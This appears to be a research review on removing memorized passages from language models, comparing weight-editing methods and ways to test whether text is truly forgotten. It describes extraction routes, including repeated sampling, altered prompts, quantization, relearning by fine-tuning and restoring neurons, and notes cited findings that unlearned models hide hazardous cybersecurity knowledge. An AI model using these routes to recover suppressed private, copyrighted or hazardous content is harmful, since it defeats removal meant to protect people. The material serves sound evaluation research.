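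AI Engram was tested on a Llama 3.2 1B model fine-tuned on TOFU's questions and answers about fictitious authors, a tenth of which were then removed. Exact memorization was measured by counting the answer tokens that the model reproduces, rescaled so that 1 is the score before the edit and 0 is the score of a model that never saw the answers. AI Engram reached 0.028, while the best gradient-based method, NPO, reached 0.095. But AI Engram's privacy score, which measures how well the edited model hides that it was trained on the deleted answers, was 0.65, against 0.95 for NPO. NPO also had the higher combined score, 0.94 against 0.82. AI Engram's main advantage is speed. It took about two minutes, while the gradient-based methods typically took tens of minutes.

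Kwon and colleagues tested word-for-word recall only of short answers that the model had just learned in fine-tuning, not of long passages memorized in pretraining. The fine-tuned answers may also be easier to separate from the rest of the model.

The edit also differs from the K-FAC edit in which weights it changes. Editing only the MLP gate projections and the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each token gets, worked as well as editing every matrix. Leaving those matrices out reduced the combined score to 0.24. Merullo and colleagues changed no attention weights, so an edit aimed at one passage might need to change parts of the model that theirs did not.

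### Blocking a passage at a few tokens

A model generates text one token at a time, so an edit can stop it from reproducing a passage exactly by changing a single token. An edit could therefore target that token instead of the whole passage. Two methods, REVS and Output Vector Editing, look for the MLP neurons that promote a particular token at a particular point and change what those neurons output.

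An MLP neuron corresponds to one column v of the down projection. When the neuron has activation a, it adds av to the token's vector. At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix K turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If k_t is the column of K for token t, the neuron directly adds a(k_t · v) to the score of t, apart from a final rescaling of the vector.

In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) lower the rank of chosen tokens in these scores. They take the two rarest tokens of a sensitive string, such as an email address, and find the layers whose output ranks them highly. Within each layer, they pick neurons that are both strongly active and closely associated with the token. For each of these neurons, they calculate a score for every token, lower the target token's score, and convert the scores back into a new vector v. They repeat this until the target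 token's rank is low enough.

Ashuach and colleagues collected 205 email addresses and 203 web addresses that Llama 3 8B had memorized in pretraining. They used REVS to remove 50 from each collection and checked how many of the others the model still reproduced exactly. It reproduced 65.7% of the other email addresses but only 30.9% of the other web addresses. REVS still had the best overall score of the seven methods they compared. But an edit that makes the model lose more than two-thirds of the untargeted web addresses isn't precise, even if general benchmarks hardly change. The researchers chose the settings on other data and reused them for the web addresses, which may explain part of the loss.

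Output Vector Editing, from Hakimi and colleagues, replaces the repeated adjustment with a single calculation. It asks for a change of δ in the neuron's score for the target token and no change in its scores for all other tokens. This is usually impossible, because in OLMo 7B, v has 4,096 entries, while the vocabulary has 50,304 columns in K. The method therefore chooses the change to v with the smallest total squared error over the whole vocabulary:

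Δv = δ(KKᵀ)⁻¹k_t.

The target token's score changes by only c_tδ, where c_t = k_tᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹k_t is a fraction between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. Over the vocabulary, these fractions sum to the number of entries in v, so in OLMo 7B a token gets on average 4,096/50,304, or about 8%, of the requested change. The remaining error appears as small changes in other tokens' scores.

To compensate, Hakimi and colleagues request a large change. If a neuron adds 1 to the target token's score, they ask for −20, a change of −21. The result is 1 − 21c_t. At the average fraction of 0.08, the neuron's contribution goes from 1 to about −0.7, so it lowers the token's score. At 0.2, the contribution goes to −3.2. At 0.03, it only falls to 0.37, so the neuron still raises the score.

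Changing the neurons' output vectors works better than deleting them. Under greedy decoding, OLMo 7B still reproduced 14.5% of the passages after Output Vector Editing, compared with 49.8% after the same neurons' output vectors were set to zero. The choice of neurons also matters, since the model still reproduced 99.5% of the passages after the edit was applied to random neurons in the same layers.

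### How to choose the positions

The simplest choice of target token is the first token of the continuation that is not a common function word, punctuation mark or single letter. Hakimi and colleagues compared this with the rarest token and with the token that their formula predicts will be easiest to suppress. Each edit could make at most five updates, each changing one neuron's output vector.

| Position | Still recited under greedy decoding | Damage to other contexts |
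|---|---|---|
| First eligible token | 41.5% | 6.9% |
| Rarest token | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Easiest to suppress | 36.0% | 10.7% |

The last column shows how many of the model's correct predictions became wrong on sentences from elsewhere. In these sentences, the correct next word is a token that one of the edits targeted, or the first eligible token.

REVS selects rare tokens for its edits, and they seem like good targets because few other texts use them. But in Output Vector Editing, rare tokens tend to have low values of c_t, so the edit has little effect. The low damage in the middle row is probably due more to the edit's weakness than to its precision.

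The full method blocks the passage at several positions. For each eligible token, it estimates how much an edit would reduce the chosen neurons' support for that token, then divides this by the size of the weight change. It edits at the position with the highest ratio, recalculates the ratios on the edited model, and repeats until it has made five updates. With the same limit of five updates, editing at several positions reduced greedy recitation from 36.0% to 14.5%. Part of the gain may come from making more updates, since this version averaged 5.0 per passage, compared with 2.9 for the single-position version. Raising the limit to 20 reduced recitation to 1.1%.

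In the five-update version, about 91% of the updates fall in the last eight of the model's 32 layers, and 44% fall in the last layer. Neurons in these layers act almost directly on the output, so the edit resembles a penalty on certain tokens that applies when certain neurons are active. It leaves in place much of what the model computes about the passage in earlier layers.

### Damage to other uses of the same token

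An edit that blocks the word "fortune" in the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* also makes the word less likely in other texts where the edited neurons are active. Hakimi and colleagues measured this effect on about 35,000 test contexts in which the unedited OLMo 7B correctly predicted one of the relevant tokens. After Output Vector Editing with five updates, the model got 19.3% of them wrong, compared with 4.1% after REVS. With 20 updates, Output Vector Editing raised the error rate to 53.3%.

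Part of the gap comes from how many tokens each method blocks. In this comparison, REVS edited one token per passage instead of its usual two, while Output Vector Editing could block several. The test contexts cover every method's targets, so many of them need a token that REVS did not edit. The figures fairly measure total harm, but they do not show that REVS is almost five times as precise per blocked token.

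Both methods could also do more damage than measured, because the researchers kept, for each token, the contexts in which the unedited model was most confident. Less confident predictions would be easier to overturn.

General tests detect almost none of this harm. After a single edit with five updates, accuracy on three question-answering and reasoning benchmarks changed by less than 0.4 percentage points, and perplexity rose by about 0.1%, whereas the K-FAC edit raised OLMo 2's perplexity by 20%. For removing one passage, a targeted edit therefore does much less damage overall, but it concentrates that damage on a few words.

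### What happens after 100 edits?

Those results come from tests that restored the original weights after every edit. A developer who receives one request after another would have to keep the earlier edits. Hakimi and colleagues simulated this by applying 100 edits to OLMo 7B in sequence, in three orders. The unedited model had a perplexity of 16.59, and the table shows the average increase.

| Edits kept | Output Vector Editing, 5 updates each | Output Vector Editing, 20 updates each | REVS |
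|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.01 |
| 25 | +0.9 | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| 50 | +1.3 | +3.2 | +1.0 |
| 100 | +52.9 | +255.2 | +2.1 |

For the five-update version, the average perplexity increase of 52.9 comes from three very different runs, with increases of 1.5, 49.5 and 107.7. The runs differed only in the order of the same 100 passages. The increases for REVS ranged from 1.2 to 2.6. Output Vector Editing blocked more of the passages under greedy decoding, 98% against 89%, but a model whose perplexity has risen to 66 or more is of little use.

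An editing method that makes fewer updates can still change the model more. When Hakimi and colleagues edited each passage separately, REVS made about 376 updates per passage and Output Vector Editing made five. After 100 passages, however, Output Vector Editing had moved the weights about four times as far as REVS had.

The collapse may occur because the size of each requested change depends on the neuron's current score for the token. Suppose c_t = 0.2 and a neuron adds 1 to that token's score. The first edit changes this contribution to −3.2. If a later passage leads the method to the same neuron and token, the new target is 20 times as negative, and the edit moves the contribution a fifth of the way there, to −15.4. One more edit would make it −73.7. Such repeats are possible because the method does not exclude neurons that already lower a token's score, and it keeps choosing from the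 same late layers. Whether and how soon they occur would depend on the order of the passages. Capping the requested change at a fixed size would test this explanation and might also prevent the collapse.

AI Engram avoids dependence on order by design. It calculates the part for each target from the original weights, with the same denominator, and subtracts the sum:

W_edited = W − α(W₁⁺ + W₂⁺ + …).

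The edits can be applied in any order with the same result. Kwon and colleagues used this property to remove groups of 20 classes from a 1,000-class image classifier, with little loss of accuracy on the other groups. When they removed single classes from a smaller classifier, accuracy on closely related classes fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points. They have not reported removing many separate passages from a language model, where the targets would overlap far more than images of different objects.

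### The ranking reverses on other models

Hakimi and colleagues developed Output Vector Editing on OLMo 7B, partly with passages from the final test. They then applied the same settings to three other models. In the table, a passage counts as recoverable if the model nearly reproduced it in at least one of 21 outputs, produced by both greedy decoding and sampling. Each cell lists the results for Output Vector Editing with five updates, Output Vector Editing with 20 updates, and REVS, in that order.

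| Model | Recoverable passages | Damage to other contexts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 24.5% / 2.1% / 32.0% | 19.3% / 53.3% / 4.1% |
| OLMo 1B | 90.2% / 84.4% / 36.1% | 3.7% / 6.0% / 9.2% |
| SmolLM 360M | 72.7% / 65.3% / 14.0% | 5.5% / 8.2% / 5.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.7% / 18.0% / 14.0% | 4.3% / 16.0% / 12.4% |

REVS suppressed more than the five-update version on all three of the other models. On OLMo 1B and Llama 2, it also did more damage to other contexts, so both results from OLMo 7B were reversed on those two models.

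OLMo 1B and SmolLM may be too small for the least-squares formula. The average of c_t is the number of entries in the model's vectors divided by its vocabulary size, which is about 0.04 for OLMo 1B (2,048 entries) and 0.02 for SmolLM (960 entries). With Hakimi and colleagues' settings, the edit makes a neuron suppress a token only if c_t exceeds 1/21, or about 0.048. At the average c_t in either model, the edit only makes the neuron promote the token less. A stronger request might therefore restore much of the method's effect. A low average can't explain the Llama 2 result, because Llama 2's average is about 0.13, higher than OLMo 7B's.

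The Llama 2 result is weaker evidence about the two methods than it seems. A single REVS edit raised the model's average loss on ordinary text by 0.87 per token, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.4. Output Vector Editing with 20 updates left only slightly more passages recoverable and barely changed that loss. REVS ran with settings meant for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and some of its target ranks do not exist in Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000. When Hakimi and colleagues adjusted the ranks, REVS left 21.3% of passages recoverable and still severely damaged the model. The order of the two methods on Llama 2 therefore depends on how one adapts REVS. A fair comparison would tune both methods on each model and compare suppression at equal damage.

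### How many passages can a targeted edit handle?

REVS raised OLMo 7B's perplexity by about 13% for 100 passages. If perplexity kept rising at that rate, the increase would reach the K-FAC edit's 20% at roughly 160 passages. This is only a rough guide because the models and test texts differ, but it shows how quickly a series of targeted edits can do as much harm as one broad edit. The K-FAC edit also covers memorized text that nobody has listed. However, it harms arithmetic and recall of rare facts much more than it harms perplexity, and targeted edits may largely avoid that harm.

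Removing copyrighted text could require editing far more than a few hundred passages. Hakimi and colleagues test continuations of 20 tokens. A 300-page novel has roughly 100,000 tokens, or 5,000 such continuations, so removing a fully memorized novel would take far more edits than anyone has tested. Blocking one continuation may disrupt the next, since the model continues from its own output, but a user could restart the recitation by supplying the next line. Targeted edits therefore suit a phone number, an email address or a single quotation much better than a book.

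K-FADE might fill part of the gap, because it can treat a whole book as one forget set and edit the model in a few steps. The edit would still target that book, and the compute required would not have to grow with every 20 tokens. Nobody seems to have tried this with memorized books. The natural test would be to remove one book that a model can recite, then measure how well the model still recites other books by the same author and quotations that the book shares with other texts.

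A developer could also apply the K-FAC edit first and use targeted edits only for the passages that survive it, such as the opening of the US Constitution. The K-FAC edit changes how strongly the neurons in layers 23 to 25 respond, and these layers are close to or among those where Output Vector Editing makes most of its changes. The developer would therefore have to search for the neurons to target after the K-FAC edit, because those chosen on the unedited model might no longer be the ones that promote the passage.

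## How can anyone tell whether a sequence has really been forgotten?

The usual test of an edited model uses only one prompt and greedy decoding. Stronger tests change the decoding method, then the prompt, and then the weights. If a passage reappears and the tester didn't supply it, the edit only suppressed it, unless the model could have produced the text without being trained on it. If the passage doesn't reappear, the tester knows only that the methods tried failed to recover it.

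### Did the model recite the passage before the edit?

An edit can't suppress a passage that the model never recited, so the first step is to check the test set. Hakimi and colleagues searched ten million sentences from Dolma for text that OLMo 7B had memorized. They fed the model the true text and recorded its prediction for each next token, a procedure called teacher forcing. In each sentence, they kept the 20-token stretch where the predictions fitted best, provided that its BLEU score was above 0.5. (BLEU counts how many runs of one to four tokens two texts share, and 1 is a perfect match.)

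This gave 6,831 candidates. The researchers then gave the model only the text before each stretch and let it write 20 tokens on its own. It came close to the true text, with a BLEU score of at least 0.75, in only 634 cases (9.3%). For the median candidate, only the first two tokens were right.

Teacher forcing overstates recitation because it corrects every mistake before the next prediction. If the text has "home" and the model predicts "house", the next prediction still starts from "home". A model generating text on its own has to continue from "house" and soon diverges from the text. An edit that changed nothing would have appeared to suppress 91% of the full set of 6,831 candidates.

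Merullo and colleagues avoided this problem with their Dolma passages by requiring all 48 predictions to be right.

### What happens when the model samples?

A model can pass the strict test under greedy decoding and still produce the memorized text when its output is sampled. Suppose an edit lowers the true token's probability to 0.4 at one position in a 48-token suffix and raises a wrong token's to 0.5. At the other 47 positions, the true token keeps a probability of 0.99. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token at the edited position, so the model passes. But chatbots usually sample, which means drawing each token at random according to its probability. The chance of sampling the whole suffix is 0.4 × 0.99⁴⁷ ≈ 0.25, so a user would get the passage about one time in four.

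Much smaller chances also matter if the user can try again. When each sample has a chance p of containing the passage, the chance that at least one of n samples contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. With p = 0.001, that chance is about 10% in 100 attempts and 63% in 1,000.

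*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2025) defines memorization by whether a passage is extractable, meaning that the model has at least a chosen probability of producing it at least once in n samples. *Leak@k* (2025) applies repeated sampling to unlearning and reports that supposedly forgotten information resurfaced under ordinary sampling after almost every method tested, even where greedy decoding had suggested that unlearning succeeded.

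One pass over the true text gives the probability p of an exact copy without sampling, because p is the product of the model's probabilities for each true token. This is more informative than a small number of samples. If 100 samples contain no copy, p could still be as high as about 3%, because at that value 100 samples would contain no copy roughly 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Detecting near copies requires generating text, since there are too many possible variants to score one by one. Hakimi and colleagues generated 21 outputs for each passage. One came from greedy decoding, 15 from sampling under three settings, and five from beam search, which tracks several promising continuations at once.

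Under greedy decoding alone, REVS looked slightly better than Output Vector Editing with five updates, leaving 12.6% of passages recoverable compared with 14.5%. Over all 21 outputs, recovery rose to 32.0% for REVS and 24.5% for Output Vector Editing, so Output Vector Editing did better. On a subset of 100 passages, the researchers extended the test to 76 outputs. Recovery rose from 28% to 42% for REVS, but only from 25% to 29% for Output Vector Editing.

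The difference may arise because REVS blocked only one token per passage here. If that token still has a 5% chance of being generated and the model reliably produces the rest of the passage, 100 samples will almost certainly include a copy. With two such tokens, the chance of a copy is 0.25% per sample and about 22% over 100 samples.

All of Merullo and colleagues' recitation scores come from greedy decoding, so nobody knows how often their edited models would recite under sampling. The K-FAC edit seems to disturb many predictions a little. If ten of the 48 true tokens fell to a probability of 0.5 and the others stayed near 1, the probability of sampling all 48 would be about 0.1%. Someone who drew thousands of samples would probably see the full sequence at least once, but a test with a handful of samples would probably miss it. Calculating this probability for the existing test passages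 would take one forward pass per passage.

### Do other prompts bring the passage back?

A user trying to extract a passage may begin the prompt at a different place in the text or misremember a word. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, designed stress tests for both cases. They used GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, and passages split into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation.

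The position test changes where the prompt starts or ends. Some prompts include up to 20 tokens of the true continuation, and others omit up to 29 tokens from the start of the prefix. The semantic test replaces one word at a time with a similar one. Together, the tests produce about 1,000 prompts per passage. The score is the longest stretch of the passage that the model reproduces in response to any of these prompts.

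Merullo and colleagues ran a version of the position test on their three edits. The table gives the average number of matching tokens.

| Edit | Original prompt | Altered positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (GPT-Neo) | 19 | 35 |
| Sparse fine-tuning (GPT-Neo) | 23 | 36 |
| Neuron pruning (GPT-Neo) | 4 | 14 |
| K-FAC edit (OLMo 2) | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| Truncation (OLMo 2) | 6.3 | 12.8 |
| BSN (OLMo 2) | 4.6 | 9.8 |

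Merullo and colleagues conclude that their three edits are more robust than the older methods because the matched length grew by 5 to 7 tokens, compared with 13 to 16 for the older methods. This advantage disappears in relative terms, since the matched length roughly doubled for all three edits but rose by 84% for gradient ascent and 57% for sparse fine-tuning. The two sets of results also come from very different models.

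Part of any increase comes from scoring only the best of many prompts. If the original prompt is among them, the best score can't be lower than the original's, and luck alone will make it higher. For example, if each further token has an 80% chance of matching, a single prompt yields 4 matching tokens on average, but the best of 50 independent prompts yields about 20. Real prompts overlap heavily, so the effect is smaller, but it could still account for most of a doubling. Running the same altered prompts on comparable passages that the model never saw would show how much of the increase comes from the scoring.

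The share of passages that come out whole is a better measure than the average length. Huang and colleagues report that the altered prompts raised it from 22% to 56% for gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning. Merullo and colleagues don't report this share, but the spreads they publish limit it. For the K-FAC edit, the matched length under altered positions has a mean of 13.27 and a spread of 9.34. If the spread is a standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality says that the share of passages with all 48 tokens matching is at most

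9.34² / ( 9.34² + (48 − 13.27)² ) ≈ 6.7%.

The same calculation gives upper bounds of 6.4% for truncation and 12.4% for BSN. So moving the prompt's boundaries probably didn't bring back many complete passages, which supports the claim of robustness better than the averages do. These bounds don't cover reworded prompts, which Merullo and colleagues do not report trying.

The averages also hide a difference between BSN and the K-FAC edit. If the stress test used the same Dolma passages as the main comparison, the 6% that BSN left intact contribute 0.06 × 48 ≈ 2.9 tokens to its average of 4.6. The remaining passages then match for fewer than two tokens on average, compared with about five for the K-FAC edit. The K-FAC-edited model therefore tends to start correctly and then diverge from the passage, and a longer prompt might get it past the point where it usually diverges.

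That weakness should be worse for targeted edits, which block particular tokens, because a prompt that already contains the blocked word gets around the edit. Hakimi and colleagues always started from the original prefix, even in the 76-output test, so their figures may underestimate how much text a user could recover by supplying a few more words.

### Does further training bring it back?

Developers often train a model further after editing it, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can do the same. When they train the edited model on the forgotten passage, how quickly it relearns the passage is more informative than whether it does, because any model can learn a passage from enough repetitions.

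Huang and colleagues measured how much a model retains from a single exposure by inserting new passages into one batch of Pythia 6.9B's training data and testing the model repeatedly over the next 200 steps. With 128 sequences in the batch, the model could recite about 12 tokens at best, and fewer with larger batches. If an edited model of similar size recited all 48 tokens of a suffix after one such exposure, much of the passage must already have been in its weights. A fair test would measure the baseline for never-seen passages on the same model, since OLMo 2 may learn faster than Pythia.

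Another approach is to train the model on some of the forgotten texts and test it on the others. Deeb and Roger did this with facts in 2024, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article on unlearning. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models should have lost, then asked about others that could not be deduced from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

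The same design would suit memorized passages, since a model can rarely work out one passage from another. Someone could train the K-FAC-edited model on half of the Dolma test passages and measure how much of the other half it recites. For comparison, the unedited model and a model that had never seen the passages should get the same training.

Anthropic used this kind of comparison to test GRAM, a method that confines knowledge of a dangerous subject to a removable module during training. After deleting the module, the researchers trained the model on a small amount of harmful data. The model resisted relearning the subject about as well as one whose training data had excluded it. This is much stronger evidence of forgetting than a low test score, but the experiment tested abilities rather than memorized passages, and GRAM has to be in place from the start of training.

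#### Why fine-tuned changes are fragile

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (2026) offers one reason why later training so easily reverses a change made by fine-tuning. In the quadratic approximation of the loss, the gradient term is large when the new training directly opposes the old. The curvature term can raise the loss on the fine-tuned behaviour even when the gradient term is zero. For a step of length 0.05, the curvature term adds 0.25 to the loss if the curvature along the step is 200, but only 0.0025 if it is 2.

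The experiments fine-tuned Pythia-70M on narrow data mixed with different amounts of pretraining text, and then resumed ordinary training. The larger the share of narrow data, the more the curvature term contributed to the reversal. The sharpness also lay along the direction in which ordinary training moved the weights. Gradient ascent on a small forget set is an extreme case of narrow training, so its effects should be especially easy to undo, and mixing in a retain set should make them harder to undo. This is an extrapolation, because the study used a very small model and did not test unlearning.

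The K-FAC edit involves no fine-tuning, so this account does not directly apply to it, and the arithmetic of the edit suggests a different pattern. Training on ordinary text should restore the deleted pairs slowly, because their low average curvature means that such text has little slope along them. A suppressed passage has a high loss and may have a steep slope there, so training on it, or on passages that share its directions, could restore the pairs quickly. This prediction could fail because common optimizers enlarge the steps of weights whose gradients are small, or because training could rebuild the recitation in layers that the edit did not change.

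No published study appears to have tried any form of relearning on a K-FAC-edited model. Merullo and colleagues do not claim full removal, and they cite *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) on the risk that suppressed text resurfaces. That paper found that even a model trained to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted data regained the unwanted ability after brief fine-tuning, because matching outputs had left the original ability in the weights.

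Lee and colleagues then distilled an unlearned model by training a new one, starting from random weights, on its outputs. The new model learned the behaviour without the hidden ability. A developer could also distill a model after the K-FAC edit. Because the new model would start from random weights, it could learn a passage only if the edited model still reproduced it in the distillation data. However, the extra training would remove the main advantage of a weight edit, its low compute requirement. Lee and colleagues also tested skills such as arithmetic, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with memorized passages.

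### Does rounding the weights bring it back?

People often quantize a model before running it, which compresses it by storing each weight with fewer digits. At 4 bits, each block of weights can use only 16 distinct values. If the weights in a block run from −0.08 to 0.08, neighbouring values are about 0.011 apart. An unlearning method that moves a weight by 0.001 has only about a 9% chance of pushing it across a rounding boundary. Otherwise, the edited weight rounds to the same value as the original, which undoes the edit.

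*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantizing a model can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. After unlearning with methods designed to also preserve general usefulness, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. These methods change the weights only slightly to avoid damaging the model, so rounding the weights can erase the changes.

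BSN and the K-FAC edit should be less vulnerable to quantization. BSN sets weights to zero, and rounding will not restore a weight's old value if that value was far from zero. The K-FAC edit probably makes large changes to six matrices, although the change to a typical weight depends on how much of each matrix the edit deletes. K-FADE and AI Engram may make smaller changes, depending on the strength of the edit. These are guesses, because no one seems to have published a quantization test of these edits on memorized passages. The test requires no training, and the natural control is the unedited model after quantization.

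### What can an inspection of the weights show?

A model can give a wrong answer while still ranking the right one highly internally. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for signs of this in publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

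The usual test is WMDP-cyber, a multiple-choice exam with 1,987 questions. According to 新智元, some unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when they had to pick a letter. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

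The article describes two ways the training hid the answers. In some models, text about cybersecurity acted like a trigger that disrupted the model's internal computation. In others, including those trained with gradient ascent and NPO, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then stop being the top candidate near the output.

Training with K-FADE, which takes curvature-based steps against a forget set, shifted the model's internal activations in a common direction whenever the model processed text about cybersecurity. When the researchers removed that direction from models trained with K-FADE and with another method, CUT, the share of questions for which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. One direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the answers must have remained elsewhere in the weights.

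By the same reasoning, a restoration is evidence that knowledge survived an edit only if the restored part is too small to hold that knowledge itself. In some models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made correct answers rank first again, and so few neurons are unlikely to hold a whole subject. Putting back the six original matrices after a K-FAC edit would restore all the recitation, but it would not show whether the edit had erased the text. An informative test would put back a few deleted pairs, chosen using one passage, and check whether other passages also returned.

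These findings concern knowledge rather than verbatim text. A model can explain how an attack works without having memorized any document about it, or reproduce a licence notice without having learned anything useful. With BSN, the model repeats "measure" after a memorized prefix, which resembles the trigger-like disruption, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism causes both.

Ranking can be applied to passages more directly. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues proposed a measure called exposure for secrets such as phone numbers. It compares the model's probability for the true text with its probabilities for all alternatives of the same form:

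exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true one).

The last four digits of a phone number have 10,000 possible values. The exposure is 13.3 if the true digits rank first and 1 if they rank 5,000th, which is about what chance would give. An edit may make all 10,000 endings unlikely, and so pass every generation test, while the true ending still ranks first. Someone with access to the model's probabilities could then recover the digits.

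Huang and colleagues found a limit to what inspecting a model's internals can show. They trained two copies of a small Pythia model from the same snapshot, one with a set of new passages and one without, and moved internal vectors from the first to the second. Moving vectors at the last layer usually made the second model predict the right next token. But transfers at a single component very rarely produced even four memorized tokens in a row. For most components, more than half of the successful transfers also worked when the second model computed that component's output with its own weights.

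Recitation therefore seems to draw on many parts of the model at once, and much of the same processing also produces ordinary text. Finding no trace of a passage in one layer says little about the others. It may also be wrong to think of removal as emptying a particular store, since the rest of the model could rebuild the passage from a few remaining cues.

### What would a model that never saw the passage do?

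In all the tests so far, less recitation counts as better. But if the goal is to match a model retrained without the passage, the right amount of recitation may be above zero.

Huang and colleagues measured how much of a passage a model can predict without having seen it. For passages that one copy of their model had memorized, a copy that had not been trained on them still predicted about a quarter of the tokens correctly, because much of any text can be predicted from grammar and context.

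Some complete passages are predictable too. Huang and colleagues sampled text that Pythia 6.9B recited and examined the 6% of sequences that seemed to occur very rarely in training. Of these, 54% followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, 21% were variants of more common text, 17% continued a pattern such as a numbered list, and 8% combined frequent patterns. Either a simple string search had missed other copies, or a snapshot of the model from before it trained on the sequence could already write it.

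This makes low recitation scores hard to interpret. Carlini and colleagues' trained model completed 40% of prompts, and their comparison model completed 6%. If the trained model also completed all of that 6%, then 15% of the passages that seemed memorized could be completed without memorization. The figure for Merullo and colleagues' Dolma set is probably lower, because they discarded many templates. Still, the 3.4% that remained after the K-FAC edit could be close to the rate for a model that never saw the passages, or even below it.

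Going below that level is also an error, and *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* proves a lower bound on its size. Suppose a model retrained without the forget set would give certain answers a total probability of ρ, and the edited model gives them at most α, where α is smaller than ρ. The divergence between the two models' predictions, measured in the standard way, is then at least

ρ log(ρ/α) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − α)).

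For ρ = 5%, this is about 0.04 when α = 1% and 0.26 when α = 0.01%, and it grows without limit as α approaches zero. If a retrained model would sometimes produce a passage, an edit that makes the passage impossible to produce is infinitely far from correct by this standard.

#### Membership inference

Retraining usually takes too much compute, so researchers often use membership inference instead, in which they try to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. In the simplest version, they measure the model's loss on the text and guess that it was in the training data if the loss is low. A better version subtracts another model's loss on the same text, to allow for text that is easy for any model to predict. The edited model passes if membership inference can't distinguish the forget set from comparable unseen text.

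If a membership inference attack fails to detect a sequence after editing, that is only weak evidence that the model has forgotten it, because these attacks often fail even on unedited models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that the attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They may work better on memorized passages, which are easier to detect than typical training text, but a tester should first confirm that the attack identifies those passages in the unedited model.

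A failed test can also mislead. If the forget set consists of old web pages and the unseen texts are recent, an attack may succeed by detecting differences in date or subject rather than memorization. An edit can also fail by raising the loss too far. Suppose unseen text has an average loss of 3 per token, and gradient ascent has raised the forget set's loss to 8. An attacker who looks for unusually high loss will find every text that the developer tried to hide, yet the same edit would get a perfect score on a test that flags only low loss.

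#### A cheaper substitute for retraining

Huang and colleagues trained a pair of models that allow the comparison without retraining from the beginning. They took a snapshot from partway through Pythia's training and continued training it twice on almost the same data. One copy also saw new passages at set intervals. The passages came from web pages published after Pythia's data ended, so the other copy had never seen them.

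A tester could apply the same K-FAC edit to two copies of a model, one trained on the passages and one trained without them, and then compare the copies. Editing both helps separate forgetting from the general damage the edit causes. If the edited copies give the passages similar probabilities and relearn them at similar speeds, the edit has removed nearly everything that the passages added. The OLMo models would suit this test because their data and snapshots are public. Varying the number of times each passage is repeated in training would also show whether rare passages are easier to remove than common ones, as the dilution argument predicts.

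The result would apply most directly to passages learned late in training. A passage repeated at intervals over trillions of tokens may be stored in different directions from one inserted over a few thousand steps.

### A minimal test protocol

These tests need very different amounts of compute, but all of the following are practical for a model with one billion weights, and most are practical for one with seven billion.

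1. **Choose the passages.** Keep only those that the unedited model recites when it generates alone. Record how often each occurs in the training data, and set a test group aside before choosing the edit's settings. Add unseen passages of the same kinds.
2. **Measure the floor.** Give the same prefixes to a snapshot from before the passages appeared, or to a similar model trained on other text.
3. **Vary the decoding.** Report strict and loose matches under greedy decoding. Then calculate the probability p of each exact suffix and the chance of at least one copy in 100 samples. Draw some samples as well, to catch near copies.
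4. **Vary the prompt.** Shorten, extend and reword each prefix, and report the share of passages that come out whole. Use the same alterations on the unseen passages.
5. **Change the weights.** Round them to 4 bits. Separately, fine-tune one copy of the edited model on ordinary text and another on half of the passages, and test the other half. Give the unedited model and the one from step 2 the same treatment.
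6. **Control for damage.** Repeat steps 3 and 4 on a model with random deletions in the same layers, matched to the edit in perplexity and in its ranking of likely tokens.

Merullo and colleagues' published results cover the greedy part of step 3 and the changes of position in step 4. An edit that reduces recitation to the floor in both steps, and does so better than random damage, supports a claim of suppression. For a claim of removal, the edited model should also relearn the passages in step 5 no faster than a model that never saw them learns them.
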